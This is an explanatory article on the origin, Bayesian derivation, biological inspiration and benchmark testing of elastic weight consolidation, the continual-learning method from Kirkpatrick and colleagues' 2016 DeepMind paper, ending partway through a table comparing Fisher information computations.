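# The origin of elastic weight consolidation: the 2016 DeepMind paper by Kirkpatrick and colleagues

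## Catastrophic forgetting and the mouse studies that suggested a remedy

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a method for training a neural network on one task after another without losing its ability to do the earlier ones. While the network learns a new task, EWC penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the previous tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* and tested it on images of handwritten digits and on Atari video games. Thirteen of the fourteen authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and the other, Claudia Clopath, worked in the bioengineering department of Imperial College London. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 2 December 2016, revised it on 25 January 2017 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*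 (PNAS) on 14 March 2017. The problem was almost thirty years old, and their solution drew on experiments with mice.

### How training on one task destroys another

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the output to the next layer. Here, "weights" also includes biases, the constants that each layer adds. A network for reading digits takes in the brightness of each pixel and outputs a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. Whatever it has learned about digits is stored in its weights.

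Training sets those weights. It needs a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the network does on a task, and a procedure for making the loss smaller. The usual procedure is gradient descent. It works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly, and then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is a small number that sets the step size. After many thousands of steps, the network usually does the task well.

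Forgetting can occur when a network's training switches to a new task. Suppose a network has only two weights. Task A is solved when the first weight equals 2, whatever the value of the second, so its loss is (w₁ − 2)². Task B is solved when the weights sum to zero, so its loss is (w₁ + w₂)². Training on A leaves the network at w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0. If the network is then trained on B alone, gradient descent lowers both weights by equal amounts, because the slope of B's loss is the same for each, and stops at w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1. The network now solves B but no longer solves A, although w₁ = 2, w₂ = −2 would solve both. Training on B doesn't favour that solution because B's loss contains no information about A.

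Real networks have far more than two weights, so many settings of those weights can work for both tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that a good solution for task B therefore probably lies close to the one already found for task A. Ordinary training does not steer the weights toward that nearby solution.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff in 1990, first reported that a neural network can abruptly lose an earlier task when it trains on a new one. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference; it is now commonly called catastrophic forgetting. *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* repeats Robert French's 1999 diagnosis that every input passes through one shared set of weights and the learning procedure cannot protect old learning that is still useful. Any method that follows the gradient of the error on current data and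 ignores past data is therefore at risk.

Continual learning is the ability to learn tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues consider it necessary for general intelligence because, in realistic settings, tasks may not be labelled, may switch without warning and may not recur for a long time.

### The remedies available in 2016

The simplest way to avoid forgetting is to mix examples from all the tasks during training, so that each step lowers their combined loss and the weights settle on values that suit every task. Researchers had already trained single agents to play several Atari games this way. But this method needs the data from every task at the same time, and an agent that meets its tasks one by one does not have them.

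A system can prevent forgetting by recording data from old tasks and replaying them during later training. Kirkpatrick and colleagues call this impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the amount of data to store and replay grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Their own Atari agent used a short-term replay buffer for each game alongside EWC.

Another option was to give each task new weights. In progressive networks, which Andrei Rusu and colleagues proposed in 2016, each task gets its own network, or column, with sideways connections to the existing columns. According to *Continual deep reinforcement learning with task-agnostic policy distillation*, this design resists forgetting and still lets new tasks draw on old ones. Its drawback is that the network grows with each task, which six of the EWC paper's authors knew well because they had also helped propose progressive networks.

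One could also train a separate network for each game and then use those networks to teach a single one. But this requires many networks, and the single one must still be trained on all the games together. Kirkpatrick and colleagues wanted a single network of fixed size that needed little extra computation. Older proposals had tried to limit forgetting in a single network by reducing the overlap between its internal representations. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* lists larger networks and sparser representations as ways to do this. EWC instead lets tasks share a network and protects particular weights in it.

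### What happened to the mice

The case for protecting particular connections came from studies of the cortex. Most excitatory connections between neurons there end on dendritic spines, tiny protrusions from the branches (dendrites) where a neuron receives its inputs. A bigger spine generally means a stronger connection. Researchers can watch the same spines under a microscope in a living animal before and after it learns something.

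In 2009 Yang, Pan and Gan published *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, a study of mice whose cortical neurons carried a fluorescent protein. They thinned a small patch of skull to about 20 micrometres and imaged the same dendrites over days or months. The mice learned to run on a rotating rod that sped up from 0 to 100 revolutions per minute. Two days of training led to extra new spines in the forelimb area of the motor cortex, equal to about 5–7% of all spines there. Running a similar distance on a slow rod had no such effect, and training did not affect spine formation in the area that handles whisker sensation.

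More than three quarters of the new spines had disappeared two weeks later. The proportion of spines that formed in the first two days and were still present on day 7 correlated closely with how fast the mice could run (r = 0.93), while the total number of new spines by day 7 did not (r = −0.13). Of 42 new spines in the motor cortex, 2 remained after three months. Yang and colleagues fitted curves to the spine counts and extrapolated to an assumed lifespan of 36 months. They estimated that about 0.04% of a mouse's spines at the end of its life, perhaps two million in all, would be lasting products of one such two-day episode.

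The researchers varied training, so the experiment shows that learning a skill produces spines, but the link between surviving spines and retained skill is only a correlation. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite the study as evidence that spines grow in volume and then persist while the animal learns other tasks, but Yang and colleagues counted spines appearing and disappearing and did not measure their volume. When they switched trained mice to running backwards, they recorded how many further spines formed, not whether the old ones survived. They found that mice trained at one month of age still had the skill at four months, by which time about 30% of their early spines had gone.

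In 2015, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues tested whether a motor skill depends on the spines that change during learning. They used an engineered protein that gathers in newly formed or recently enlarged spines and shrinks them under blue light. Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi (2017) describe the experiment in *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*. After mice learned the rotating-rod task, the researchers shone the light on their motor cortex, and the mice lost what they had gained from training. Control mice, which carried only a fluorescent marker, received the same training and light but kept their skill. Shrinking spines in the same region that a different motor task had marked also left the rod skill intact, so general damage to the cortex is a poor explanation for the loss.

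Hoshiba and colleagues also report findings that fit the idea of task-specific storage. When mice that had learned the rod task then learned to cross a beam, more than half of the spines that strengthened had not strengthened during the rod task. When mice relearned the rod task after erasure, the spines that had strengthened the first time tended to strengthen again. The marked spines were in only 10–20% of neurons, according to the University of Tokyo's *Labeling and erasing synaptic memory traces in the brain*.

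The method labels only 70–80% of strengthened spines, according to *Multi-Scale Understanding of NMDA Receptor Function in Schizophrenia*. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* points out that researchers can destroy the spines but cannot restore them to see whether the skill returns. Evidence also suggests that memory depends on more than strengthened synapses. Just after mice had learned to fear a place, Susumu Tonegawa's group gave them a drug that blocked synapses from strengthening. The mice seemed to have forgotten, yet they showed fear again when the researchers used light to activate the neurons that had been active during learning. Hoshiba and colleagues take this to mean that strengthened synapses matter for recall from natural cues, even if direct stimulation can bypass them.

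Also in 2015, Joseph Cichon and Wen-Biao Gan found that two motor tasks produced calcium signals and enlarged spines on separate branches of the same type of neuron in mice. Afferni, Cascino-Milani and colleagues (2022), who review this work in *A neuro-inspired computational model of life-long learning and catastrophic interference*, report that when Cichon and Gan suppressed a class of inhibitory neurons, both tasks activated spines on the same branches, and learning the second task interfered with memory of the first. According to the university's press release, carried by Neuroscience News, the animal lost what it had just learned. This is the closest of the mouse results to catastrophic forgetting in a network, but the evidence is indirect. The suppressed neurons may do other things besides keeping tasks apart, and neuroscientists still disagree about how independently the branches of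 a neuron act in a behaving animal.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues go slightly beyond the evidence when they conclude that the erasure experiments show causally that mechanisms protecting strengthened synapses are critical for retaining a skill. Using light to shrink the spines destroyed the skill, which shows that the skill needed the spines, but the experiment did not test what normally keeps them in place. Cichon and Gan did disrupt a form of protection, the separation of tasks onto different branches. Neither experiment tested whether the brain makes a connection harder to change because a task depends on it.

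### A spring for every weight

Kirkpatrick and colleagues nevertheless adopted that last idea. Synaptic consolidation is the process by which some connections become stable and hard to change after learning. EWC imitates it by attaching an imaginary spring between each weight and its anchor, the value the weight had when the network finished the old task. Moving a weight stretches its spring and adds to the loss. The more a weight affects performance on the old task, the stiffer its spring, so weights that hardly matter can move almost freely. In the two-weight example, springs of equal stiffness would pull both weights back and leave the network somewhere between the two tasks, good at neither. With a spring on the first weight alone, training goes straight to w₁ = 2, w₂ = −2. The difficulty in a real network is finding out which weights need stiff springs, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues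 use probability theory to do this.

### How far the analogy goes

The mouse studies were a useful source of ideas for EWC, but its spring-like penalty leaves out much of what happens in a mouse's brain. An EWC network changes the values of a fixed set of weights, whereas Yang and colleagues saw the cortex grow and discard connections. The removal of old spines correlated with skill (r = 0.94) as strongly as the survival of new ones did. As tasks accumulate, EWC can only hold a weight more tightly, but brains also let go of things. EWC also calculates each weight's importance from the behaviour of the whole network and stores it with the weight's old value. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest that a synapse could keep comparable records in its short-term and long-term forms of plasticity, but they don't test this. Afferni and colleagues call the network biologically implausible.

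Kirkpatrick and colleagues also use the algorithm to support a claim about the brain. Because EWC works in large networks, they write, current theories of synaptic consolidation scale up, and this is "prima facie evidence" that the same principles may be fundamental to learning and memory in the brain. In a post on DeepMind's website, *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2017), they note that earlier support for these theories came mainly from very simple examples. The success of EWC therefore removes one possible doubt, that protecting individual connections might work only in toy models.

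The success of elastic weight consolidation is weak evidence that brains use the same method, because other methods also reduce forgetting. Replay does, and so does adding a new column to the network for each task. Afferni and colleagues built a model of the hippocampus in which a novelty signal switches learning on and inhibitory connections keep memories apart. It reduced forgetting on handwritten digits without penalizing changes to important weights. These successes don't show which of the methods the brain uses, and it may use several. The DeepMind post distinguishes synaptic consolidation from systems consolidation, in which fast-learning parts of the brain pass memories to slower ones through recall, sometimes during dreams. A working algorithm shows that a mechanism would be sufficient for some job under the conditions of the test, but only experiments on brains can show that the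 brain has that mechanism.

A small change of wording suggests that the authors or their reviewers saw the gap. The arXiv text states that synaptic consolidation in brains "enables" continual learning by making vital synapses less plastic. The PNAS manuscript, compiled on 20 January 2017, states that it "might enable" continual learning. The later wording is still the right one, because *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*, a 2026 paper, describes what determines how long spines last as only partly understood.

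The PNAS manuscript proposes a way to distinguish EWC from cascade models, an older family of theories about memory in synapses. In cascade models, how easily a synapse changes depends on how often it has been strengthened, whereas in EWC it depends on how important the synapse is to a task. An experiment could in principle compare synapses with similar histories of strengthening but different importance for a skill the animal has kept. The light-sensitive protein of 2015 is not enough for this, since it marks a spine that has recently grown, whether or not the skill depends on it.

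## Deriving the penalty from Bayes' rule, and where the derivation stops holding

To set the stiffness of each spring, Kirkpatrick and colleagues treat training as finding the most probable weights given the data. For two tasks, this reasoning leads to a short formula with a clear justification, but part of that justification fails from the third task on.

### From Bayes' rule to a quadratic penalty

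Let θ stand for all the weights in a network and D for its training data. In logarithms, Bayes' rule is

log p(θ | D) = log p(D | θ) + log p(θ) − log p(D)

The left side is the log of the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given the data. On the right, log p(D | θ) measures how well the weights predict the data. For a network that outputs probabilities, it is normally the training loss with its sign reversed. The prior, p(θ), describes which weights were plausible before any data arrived. The term log p(D) doesn't involve the weights, so it doesn't affect which weights are most probable.

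Now suppose the data consist of two parts, D_A for task A and D_B for task B. A learner can apply Bayes' rule to task A first and then use the resulting posterior as its prior for task B:

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B | D_A)

The left side describes weights that suit both tasks, but the right side depends on the examples from task A only through the posterior p(θ | D_A), which contains all the information they provide about the weights. A learner that could store this distribution exactly would not need to replay old data.

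The last term follows a correction by the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017). The original paper has log p(D_B) there, which would be right if the two data sets were fully independent. But they are independent only once the weights are known. Until then, task A's data changes what one should expect of task B's. The error doesn't affect EWC, because the term doesn't contain θ.

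The exact posterior of a large network is far too complicated to compute, since it gives a probability to every combination of weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues therefore use the Laplace approximation, following David MacKay's 1992 work on neural networks. It replaces the posterior with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution centred on the posterior's peak, with the curvature found there. Training on task A has already located a peak, at weights θ∗. The slope at a peak is zero, so for small movements the log posterior falls with the square of the distance:

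−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ ½ Σᵢ Hᵢ (θᵢ − θ∗ᵢ)² + constant

Here Hᵢ is the curvature along weight i, or the precision of the Gaussian. A large Hᵢ means the Gaussian is narrow and task A tightly constrains the weight, while a small Hᵢ means many values would work about equally well. This version already ignores interactions between weights, a simplification with its own drawbacks.

EWC estimates the curvature with a quantity called the Fisher information, Fᵢ, and adds a setting, λ, for how much the old task counts against the new one. The network then learns task B by minimising

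L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ∗ᵢ)²

where L_B is the loss on task B alone. In the spring picture, λFᵢ is the stiffness of weight i's spring and θ∗ᵢ is its anchor.

### What the Fisher information measures

The Fisher information measures how strongly a network's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. To compute it for one weight, take an input x from task A and draw a label y at random according to the trained network's own predictions. Find how fast log p(y | x, θ) changes as the weight moves, square that slope, and average the result over many inputs and labels:

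Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θᵢ)², measured at θ = θ∗

For example, suppose a network with a single weight w and input x assigns the answer "yes" a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). The slope of the label's log probability with respect to w is x(1 − p) when the label is "yes" and −xp when it is "no". The Fisher information is the average of the squared slopes, weighted by p and 1 − p, which equals x²p(1 − p). For x = 1, that is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. For x = 0, the weight has no influence on the answer, so its Fisher information is zero.

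Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite three properties that make the Fisher information suitable. Near a minimum of the loss, it is equivalent to the loss's second derivative, which is the curvature used in the Laplace approximation. It requires only first derivatives, which training computes anyway. It is also positive semi-definite, meaning that it never implies negative curvature, so the penalty cannot push a weight away from its value after task A. In the one-weight network, the Fisher information matches the curvature exactly, because the second derivative of the loss is also x²p(1 − p), whatever the label. In a deep network the match is only approximate, and Huszár's derivation assumes that the network's predictions on task A are nearly perfect.

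Researchers differ in how they compute the average. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks*, for example, uses the labels recorded in the data instead of labels drawn from the model, which gives what is known as the empirical Fisher. The original paper left room for such differences because, according to *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), it did not describe its implementation well and came with no official code.

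### An example with two weights

Suppose that training on task A ends at θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 1, with Fisher information of 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, so task A depends heavily on θ₁ and hardly at all on θ₂. Let task B's loss be ½(θ₁² + θ₂²), which is lowest when both weights are zero, and set λ = 1. Each weight then settles at Fᵢ/(1 + Fᵢ), where the pull of task B's loss balances the pull of the penalty. The results below assume that task A's loss is the quadratic that the Fisher information describes.

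| Penalty while learning B | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 5.05 | 0 |
| Uniform, stiffness 5.05 on both weights | (0.835, 0.835) | 0.138 | 0.697 |
| EWC, stiffness 10 and 0.1 | (0.909, 0.091) | 0.083 | 0.417 |

The uniform penalty has the same average stiffness as EWC but does worse on both tasks, because it restricts θ₂ unnecessarily and lets θ₁ move too far. Changing its strength doesn't fix this. A uniform penalty strong enough to match EWC's loss on task A raises the loss on task B to 0.76, and one weak enough to match EWC on task B raises the loss on task A to 0.63.

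This example makes EWC look better than it is, because task A's loss is exactly quadratic and the two weights don't interact. Under those conditions, the penalty is an exact substitute for task A's data, so EWC finds the same weights as training on both tasks together.

### The price of a simple formula

In a real network the Gaussian is accurate only near θ∗, and it may misjudge the effect of moving a weight further away. Huszár notes that, under certain conditions, the Laplace approximation becomes exact with infinite data, but with finite data it tends to make the posterior too narrow. Kirkpatrick and colleagues call their approximation "crude" in the PNAS manuscript and describe its reliance on a single point as a significant weakness, partly because of a test in which they added noise to the weights of an Atari agent.

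Ignoring interactions between weights can cause errors even close to the anchor. Suppose task A's loss is (θ₁ + θ₂)² and its anchor is (0, 0). Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the loss at 0, because the sum does not change. Raising both weights by 1 increases the loss to 4. EWC uses only the curvature along each weight separately, so it assigns both changes the same penalty of 2.

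The full Fisher information matrix includes these interactions, but its size is the square of the number of weights, so the matrix for a network with a million weights has a trillion entries. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) instead stored a compressed approximation of the interactions within blocks of weights. Their method stayed above 90% accuracy over 50 tasks made by shuffling the pixels of handwritten digits, and substantially outperformed related methods. It also updates a single approximation after every task instead of adding separate penalties, so the gain over EWC may not come from the interactions alone.

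EWC also drops the original prior p(θ). Huszár restores it as a Gaussian centred on zero, which corresponds to weight decay, the common practice of pulling all weights slightly towards zero during training. This prior adds the same small amount to every weight's penalty coefficient.

The setting λ is another departure from Bayes' rule. Because the Fisher information is an average over examples, the derivation requires multiplying it by N_A, the number of examples in task A. EWC replaces N_A with λ, which researchers can tune, and Huszár presents this as a way to control an approximation whose quality depends on the sample size. If L_B is an average over task B's examples, as it is in most software, the λ that matches the derivation is N_A/N_B, which is 1 for two tasks of equal size. If tuning produces a very different λ, it is probably compensating for other errors in the approximation, and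 Bayes' rule no longer explains its value.

These simplifications keep EWC's running time proportional to the number of weights and the number of training examples. Earlier methods with similar penalties were slower. In 2002 Robert French and Nick Chater fed random inputs to a network to build a quadratic approximation of its old error surface, but they had to recompute the curvature at each sample. ELLA, published by Eric Eaton and Paul Ruvolo in 2013, had to invert matrices with as many rows as there were weights, so researchers applied it mainly to linear and logistic regression. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also compare EWC to Laplace propagation, a 2004 method by Eleazar Eskin, Alex Smola and S. V. N. Vishwanathan that treats each subtask as one factor of the posterior. EWC's main novelty was therefore to make this older idea efficient enough for deep networks.

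### The third task

The published derivation covers two tasks. For a third, Kirkpatrick and colleagues write that EWC keeps the weights close to those learned for both tasks A and B. They add that either two separate penalties or a single one can do this, because the sum of two quadratic penalties is itself quadratic.

Huszár objected that this counts task A twice. During training on task B, the penalty pulls the weights towards task A's solution, so the final weights already reflect both tasks. A penalty anchored at those weights therefore protects both tasks, and keeping A's original penalty as well counts task A again.

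An example with a single parameter shows the problem. Suppose task A's loss is lowest at 0 and task B's at 1, both with curvature 1. Training on B under A's penalty ends at 0.5, which is also the best joint solution. EWC with separate penalties then anchors one penalty at 0 and the other at 0.5, so their sum is lowest at 0.25. If a third task, C, has its optimum at 2 and the same curvature, the best joint solution is 1, the average of 0, 1 and 2, but training on C under the two penalties ends at 0.83. That result is a weighted average of the three optima in which A counts for one half, C for one third and B for only one sixth.

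Merging the two penalties doesn't remove the error, because their sum is a spring of stiffness 2 anchored at 0.25. Bayes' rule calls for a spring of stiffness 2 anchored at 0.5, where training on task B ended. In general, the network should add up the Fisher information from all earlier tasks, each multiplied by its own λ, and anchor one penalty at the most recent weights:

L(θ) = L_C(θ) + ½ Σᵢ (λ_A F_A,i + λ_B F_B,i)(θᵢ − θ∗_B,i)²

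Here θ∗_B denotes the weights at the end of task B. This version also saves memory because each new task updates the same total stiffness and anchor, so storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks. Its accuracy still depends on the approximation for task A, which uses Fisher information computed from the weights at the end of that task. That information may be out of date once the weights have changed.

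PNAS published Huszár's objection as a letter in 2018, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues published a reply. The dispute is hard to settle with test scores because, as Huszár pointed out, experiments may not reveal the bias. Giving later tasks a larger λ partly offsets the bias, so an automatic search for the best settings could hide it. In the one-weight example, tripling the stiffness of task B's spring moves the combined anchor from 0.25 to 0.375. No finite stiffness moves it to 0.5, and every increase makes the weight harder to move when the next task arrives.

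Separate penalties can be correct if each has the right anchor. Huszár derives a formula that shifts each anchor to remove the influence of earlier tasks. In the example, it moves B's anchor from 0.5 to 1, the optimum for task B alone, and the penalties anchored at 0 and 1 then balance at 0.5. Keeping separate penalties takes more memory than keeping a single one, but it lets a network return to an old data set, drop the penalty for that data and learn it again without counting it twice.

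Jonathan Schwarz and colleagues adopted the single penalty in 2018 in a variant called online EWC. *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* gives a second derivation of this penalty that doesn't start from Laplace's method. It starts from variational continual learning, another approximation to Bayes' rule, which trains a whole distribution over the weights instead of a single setting. The training objective balances how well that distribution predicts the new data against how far it moves from the previous one. As the importance of the second term approaches zero, the distribution shrinks to a point and the method becomes online EWC.

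*Three types of incremental learning*, published in 2022, still defines EWC in its original form, with a separate penalty for each earlier task, anchored at the weights obtained after training on that task. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* uses the online version. Results reported for "EWC" on long series of tasks may therefore come from either formula.

### When the network is full

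The PNAS version contains a mathematical test that the arXiv version lacks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues studied a linear network with 1,000 synapses, or weights, that learns to link random binary patterns to binary outcomes, one pattern after another. The problem is simple enough to solve with equations as well as by simulation. They measured memory by the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the trace a pattern has left in the network's response with the random interference from the other patterns. A pattern counts as remembered while its ratio exceeds 1.

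At first the penalty makes little difference. With or without it, the ratio for the first pattern falls roughly as √(1000/t), where t is the number of patterns the network has seen, so it is about 10 after ten patterns and 2 after 250. As t approaches 1,000, roughly the network's capacity, the ratio begins to fall exponentially under plain gradient descent because new patterns overwrite old ones. With EWC it continues to follow a power law, which is a much slower decline, and the network retains a larger share of its patterns near capacity.

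EWC achieves this by learning more and more slowly. The total Fisher information grows in proportion to the number of patterns, so each new pattern moves the weights less than the one before. Since the patterns are random, no weight should matter much more than any other, and the penalty grows at a similar rate on all of them. The test therefore supports the idea that slowing down protects old memories, but it barely tests EWC's distinctive feature, the choice of which weights to slow down.

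Once a network has more patterns to store than it has capacity for, EWC does worse than plain gradient descent. Its penalty on changing the weights only ever grows, so it cannot discard an old pattern to make room for a new one. Plain gradient descent quickly loses old patterns but keeps learning recent ones. EWC treats old and new patterns more evenly, so when there are too many, all of them can become unreadable at about the same time. Kirkpatrick and colleagues acknowledge that EWC is prone to this "blackout catastrophe", in which a saturated network can neither retrieve earlier memories nor store new ones. The same thing happens in standard Hopfield networks, an older mathematical model of memory.

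Cascade models, which Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott introduced in 2005, address the situation that EWC handles badly, in which a memory has been running indefinitely and must keep absorbing new experiences. Their synapses can become more plastic as well as less, so the models include both forgetting and retention. EWC starts from an empty network and solves what Kirkpatrick and colleagues call the simpler problem of protecting that network from interference.

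Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw no blackout in their experiments with digits and Atari games, and they think this is probably because those networks were operating well below capacity. An agent that keeps learning for years could not count on having spare capacity. Later researchers have therefore looked for ways to weaken the penalty. Schwarz and colleagues' online EWC can shrink the accumulated Fisher information by a constant factor before adding each new task's share, so that protection for old tasks gradually fades. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025) calls the opposite of catastrophic forgetting "catastrophic remembering" and proposes a method that adjusts each weight according to how uncertain its value is. The method gradually forgets outdated or unused information, and it works without marked task boundaries.

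## Tests on image classification: shuffled digits and later benchmarks

The derivation treats the weights as independent and the old task's loss as quadratic. Neither assumption holds for a deep network, so only experiments can show whether the penalty works. Kirkpatrick and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. For each task, they chose one random reordering of the pixels and applied it to every image. The labels stayed the same, so the network still had to name the digit. Researchers call this series of tasks permuted MNIST.

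The shuffled images look like noise to a person, but they are no harder than the originals for a fully connected network. The network links every pixel to every unit in its first layer and has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. All the tasks are therefore equally difficult for it, so if it does worse on one, the likely cause is the order in which it was trained on them.

### Three tasks in sequence

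In the first experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 400 units each (about 478,000 weights) learned three tasks in turn. It made 20 passes through each task's data and then never trained on that data again.

Under plain gradient descent, accuracy on task A dropped steeply once training on task B began, and it kept dropping as training continued on B and then on task C. (Both versions of the paper swap the letters A and B when describing this.) A penalty of equal strength on every weight slowed the forgetting of A but left the network unable to learn B properly. With EWC, the network learned B well and still remembered A.

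The comparison with the uniform penalty matters most, because it tests EWC's choice of which weights to protect. But a weaker uniform penalty would have restricted learning on task B less, and the published settings for the digit experiments don't include the strength of either penalty. Readers therefore can't check how well Kirkpatrick and colleagues tuned them.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), at EPFL in Switzerland, repeated the experiment in a paper with the same title as the original. They also found that networks trained with EWC forgot less than those trained with the alternatives, particularly on the first task, though they sometimes learned later tasks slightly less well. The team did not reach the original accuracy. They were unsure of some of the original settings, such as whether the network used batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer.

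### Ten tasks against dropout

Earlier researchers had used careful tuning and standard techniques such as dropout to achieve reasonable results on at most two permutations. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared dropout with EWC by measuring average accuracy over a series of ten tasks.

To give dropout a fair test, Kirkpatrick and colleagues switched off inputs with probability 0.2 and hidden units with probability 0.5, as earlier work had recommended. They also tried 50 random combinations of settings, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 and hidden layers of 400 to 2,000 units, and reported the best result. They trained on each task for up to 100 passes through the data, but stopped early if the error on validation images from all the permutations so far rose for more than five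 checks in a row. They then returned the network to the weights with the lowest average error on the earlier tasks.

Dropout still failed on the longer series, while EWC's error rate grew only modestly. The paper shows this result in a graph and gives no table of accuracies.

Loke and colleagues found that early stopping ended training on most tasks after only about two passes in their ten-task runs, because the error on old tasks soon began to rise. They then fixed training at ten passes per task and compared EWC with plain gradient descent. EWC preserved performance on the first permuted task much better, but its average performance across all the tasks was not clearly higher. The size of EWC's advantage on this benchmark therefore depends a good deal on the training settings.

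### Which weights the tasks share

A network could hold several tasks by giving each its own weights or by using the same weights for all of them. To find out which EWC does, Kirkpatrick and colleagues used a deeper, narrower network with six hidden layers of 100 units. In one comparison they shuffled only an 8 × 8 square in the middle of the image (8% of the pixels), and in the other a 26 × 26 square (86%). They then measured how much the two tasks' Fisher information overlapped in each layer.

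The measure starts by scaling each task's Fisher information matrix so that its diagonal entries sum to 1. If F̂₁ and F̂₂ are the scaled matrices, the overlap is 1 − d², where

d² = ½ tr(F̂₁ + F̂₂ − 2(F̂₁F̂₂)^½)

Here d is the Fréchet distance between the matrices, and tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. With only one Fisher value per weight, as in EWC's penalty, the overlap simplifies to

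overlap = Σᵢ √(F̂₁,ᵢ F̂₂,ᵢ)

The overlap is 0 if no weight matters to both tasks and 1 if every weight has the same relative importance in both. Suppose a layer has two weights, with importances of 0.9 and 0.1 for one task and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other. The overlap is √0.09 + √0.09 = 0.6, so two tasks can have a fairly high overlap even if they rely mainly on different weights.

When only the small square differed, the tasks depended on similar weights throughout the network. When the large square differed, the overlap was low in the early layers and higher near the output. This makes sense because the early layers have to read two different arrangements of pixels, while the last layers produce the same ten labels. Kirkpatrick and colleagues conclude that a network trained with EWC reuses weights where tasks have something in common. They don't report the overlap for a network trained without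 EWC, so the measurement doesn't show how much of this pattern EWC causes.

### Why shuffled digits are an easy test

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced permuted MNIST in 2013, originally to see whether networks form high-level concepts that they can reconnect to rearranged pixels. In *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, Farquhar and Gal (2018) call it an "unrealistic best case scenario". They argue that the shuffling makes each new task look entirely new to the network, so the network starts out uncertain about it. In real applications, they say, new situations often resemble old ones, and a network tends to make confident mistakes. They compare permuted MNIST to a Mars rover whose sensors are all randomly rewired whenever it reaches new terrain. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) repeats this criticism and adds that the benchmark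 is also an unusual problem for Bayesian inference.

The EPFL replication offers some support for the idea that networks forget more when tasks resemble each other. Loke and colleagues also made tasks by rotating the digits, which keeps them recognisable. Networks forgot more with rotations of 0°, 40° and 90° than with shuffled pixels. But with rotations of 0°, 10° and 20°, the results were nearly the same as for shuffled pixels, so resemblance between tasks doesn't always make forgetting worse.

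Large networks make the test even easier. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) lists a pruning method that reached 98.42% accuracy over ten permutations with two layers of 2,000 units. The paper argues that at that size, the benchmark tests little except whether a network avoids forgetting. It recommends layers of 100 or 256 units and at least ten tasks.

### When new classes arrive

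Permuted MNIST also avoids a difficulty that many applications would face, because every task uses the same ten labels. In class-incremental learning, each task brings new classes, and the network must eventually tell all of them apart without knowing which task an image came from. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) reports how EWC performed on permuted MNIST under three sets of rules:

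| Setting | What the network must do when tested | EWC's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Name the digit, knowing which task it comes from | 95.38% |
| Domain-incremental | Name the digit without knowing the task | 91.04% |
| Class-incremental | Identify both the digit and the task | 26.32% |

The original experiment resembles the domain-incremental setting, since its tasks shared one set of labels. EWC's success there is weak evidence that it would succeed in the class-incremental setting, even on the same images.

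Farquhar and Gal found a similar contrast on Split MNIST, which divides the unshuffled digits into five tasks, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. When the network was told which pair to choose from, EWC and the other methods they tested all did well. When it had to choose among all ten digits, the network trained with EWC classified only the latest pair correctly. Such a network may still be able to tell a 0 from a 1, but it may answer 7 when it sees a 1 because it learned about 7s more recently. A method that trained a second network to generate imitations of old data was almost perfect on the same test.

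This failure must come from EWC's approximations or from the training, not from Bayes' rule. If all ten outputs are active from the start, the loss on the first task already penalises the network for classifying a 1 as a 7, and the exact posterior would preserve that information. One possible cause is the way researchers calculate the Fisher information.

### Five ways to compute the Fisher information

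Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not explain how they calculated it for the digit tasks. As Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, point out, an exact calculation has to cover every possible label, so its cost grows with the number of labels. Researchers have adopted various shortcuts. Gido van de Ven compared five versions in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, using Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of small colour photographs into five pairs. In both cases the network knew which pair it had to choose from. He ran each version 30 times and reported its average accuracy at its best λ:

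| Version | How it treats the examples and labels | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Uses every label, weighted by the network's probabilities | 99.12% | 84.91% |
| Exact on a subset | Does the same for 500 random examples | 98.93% | 84.57% |
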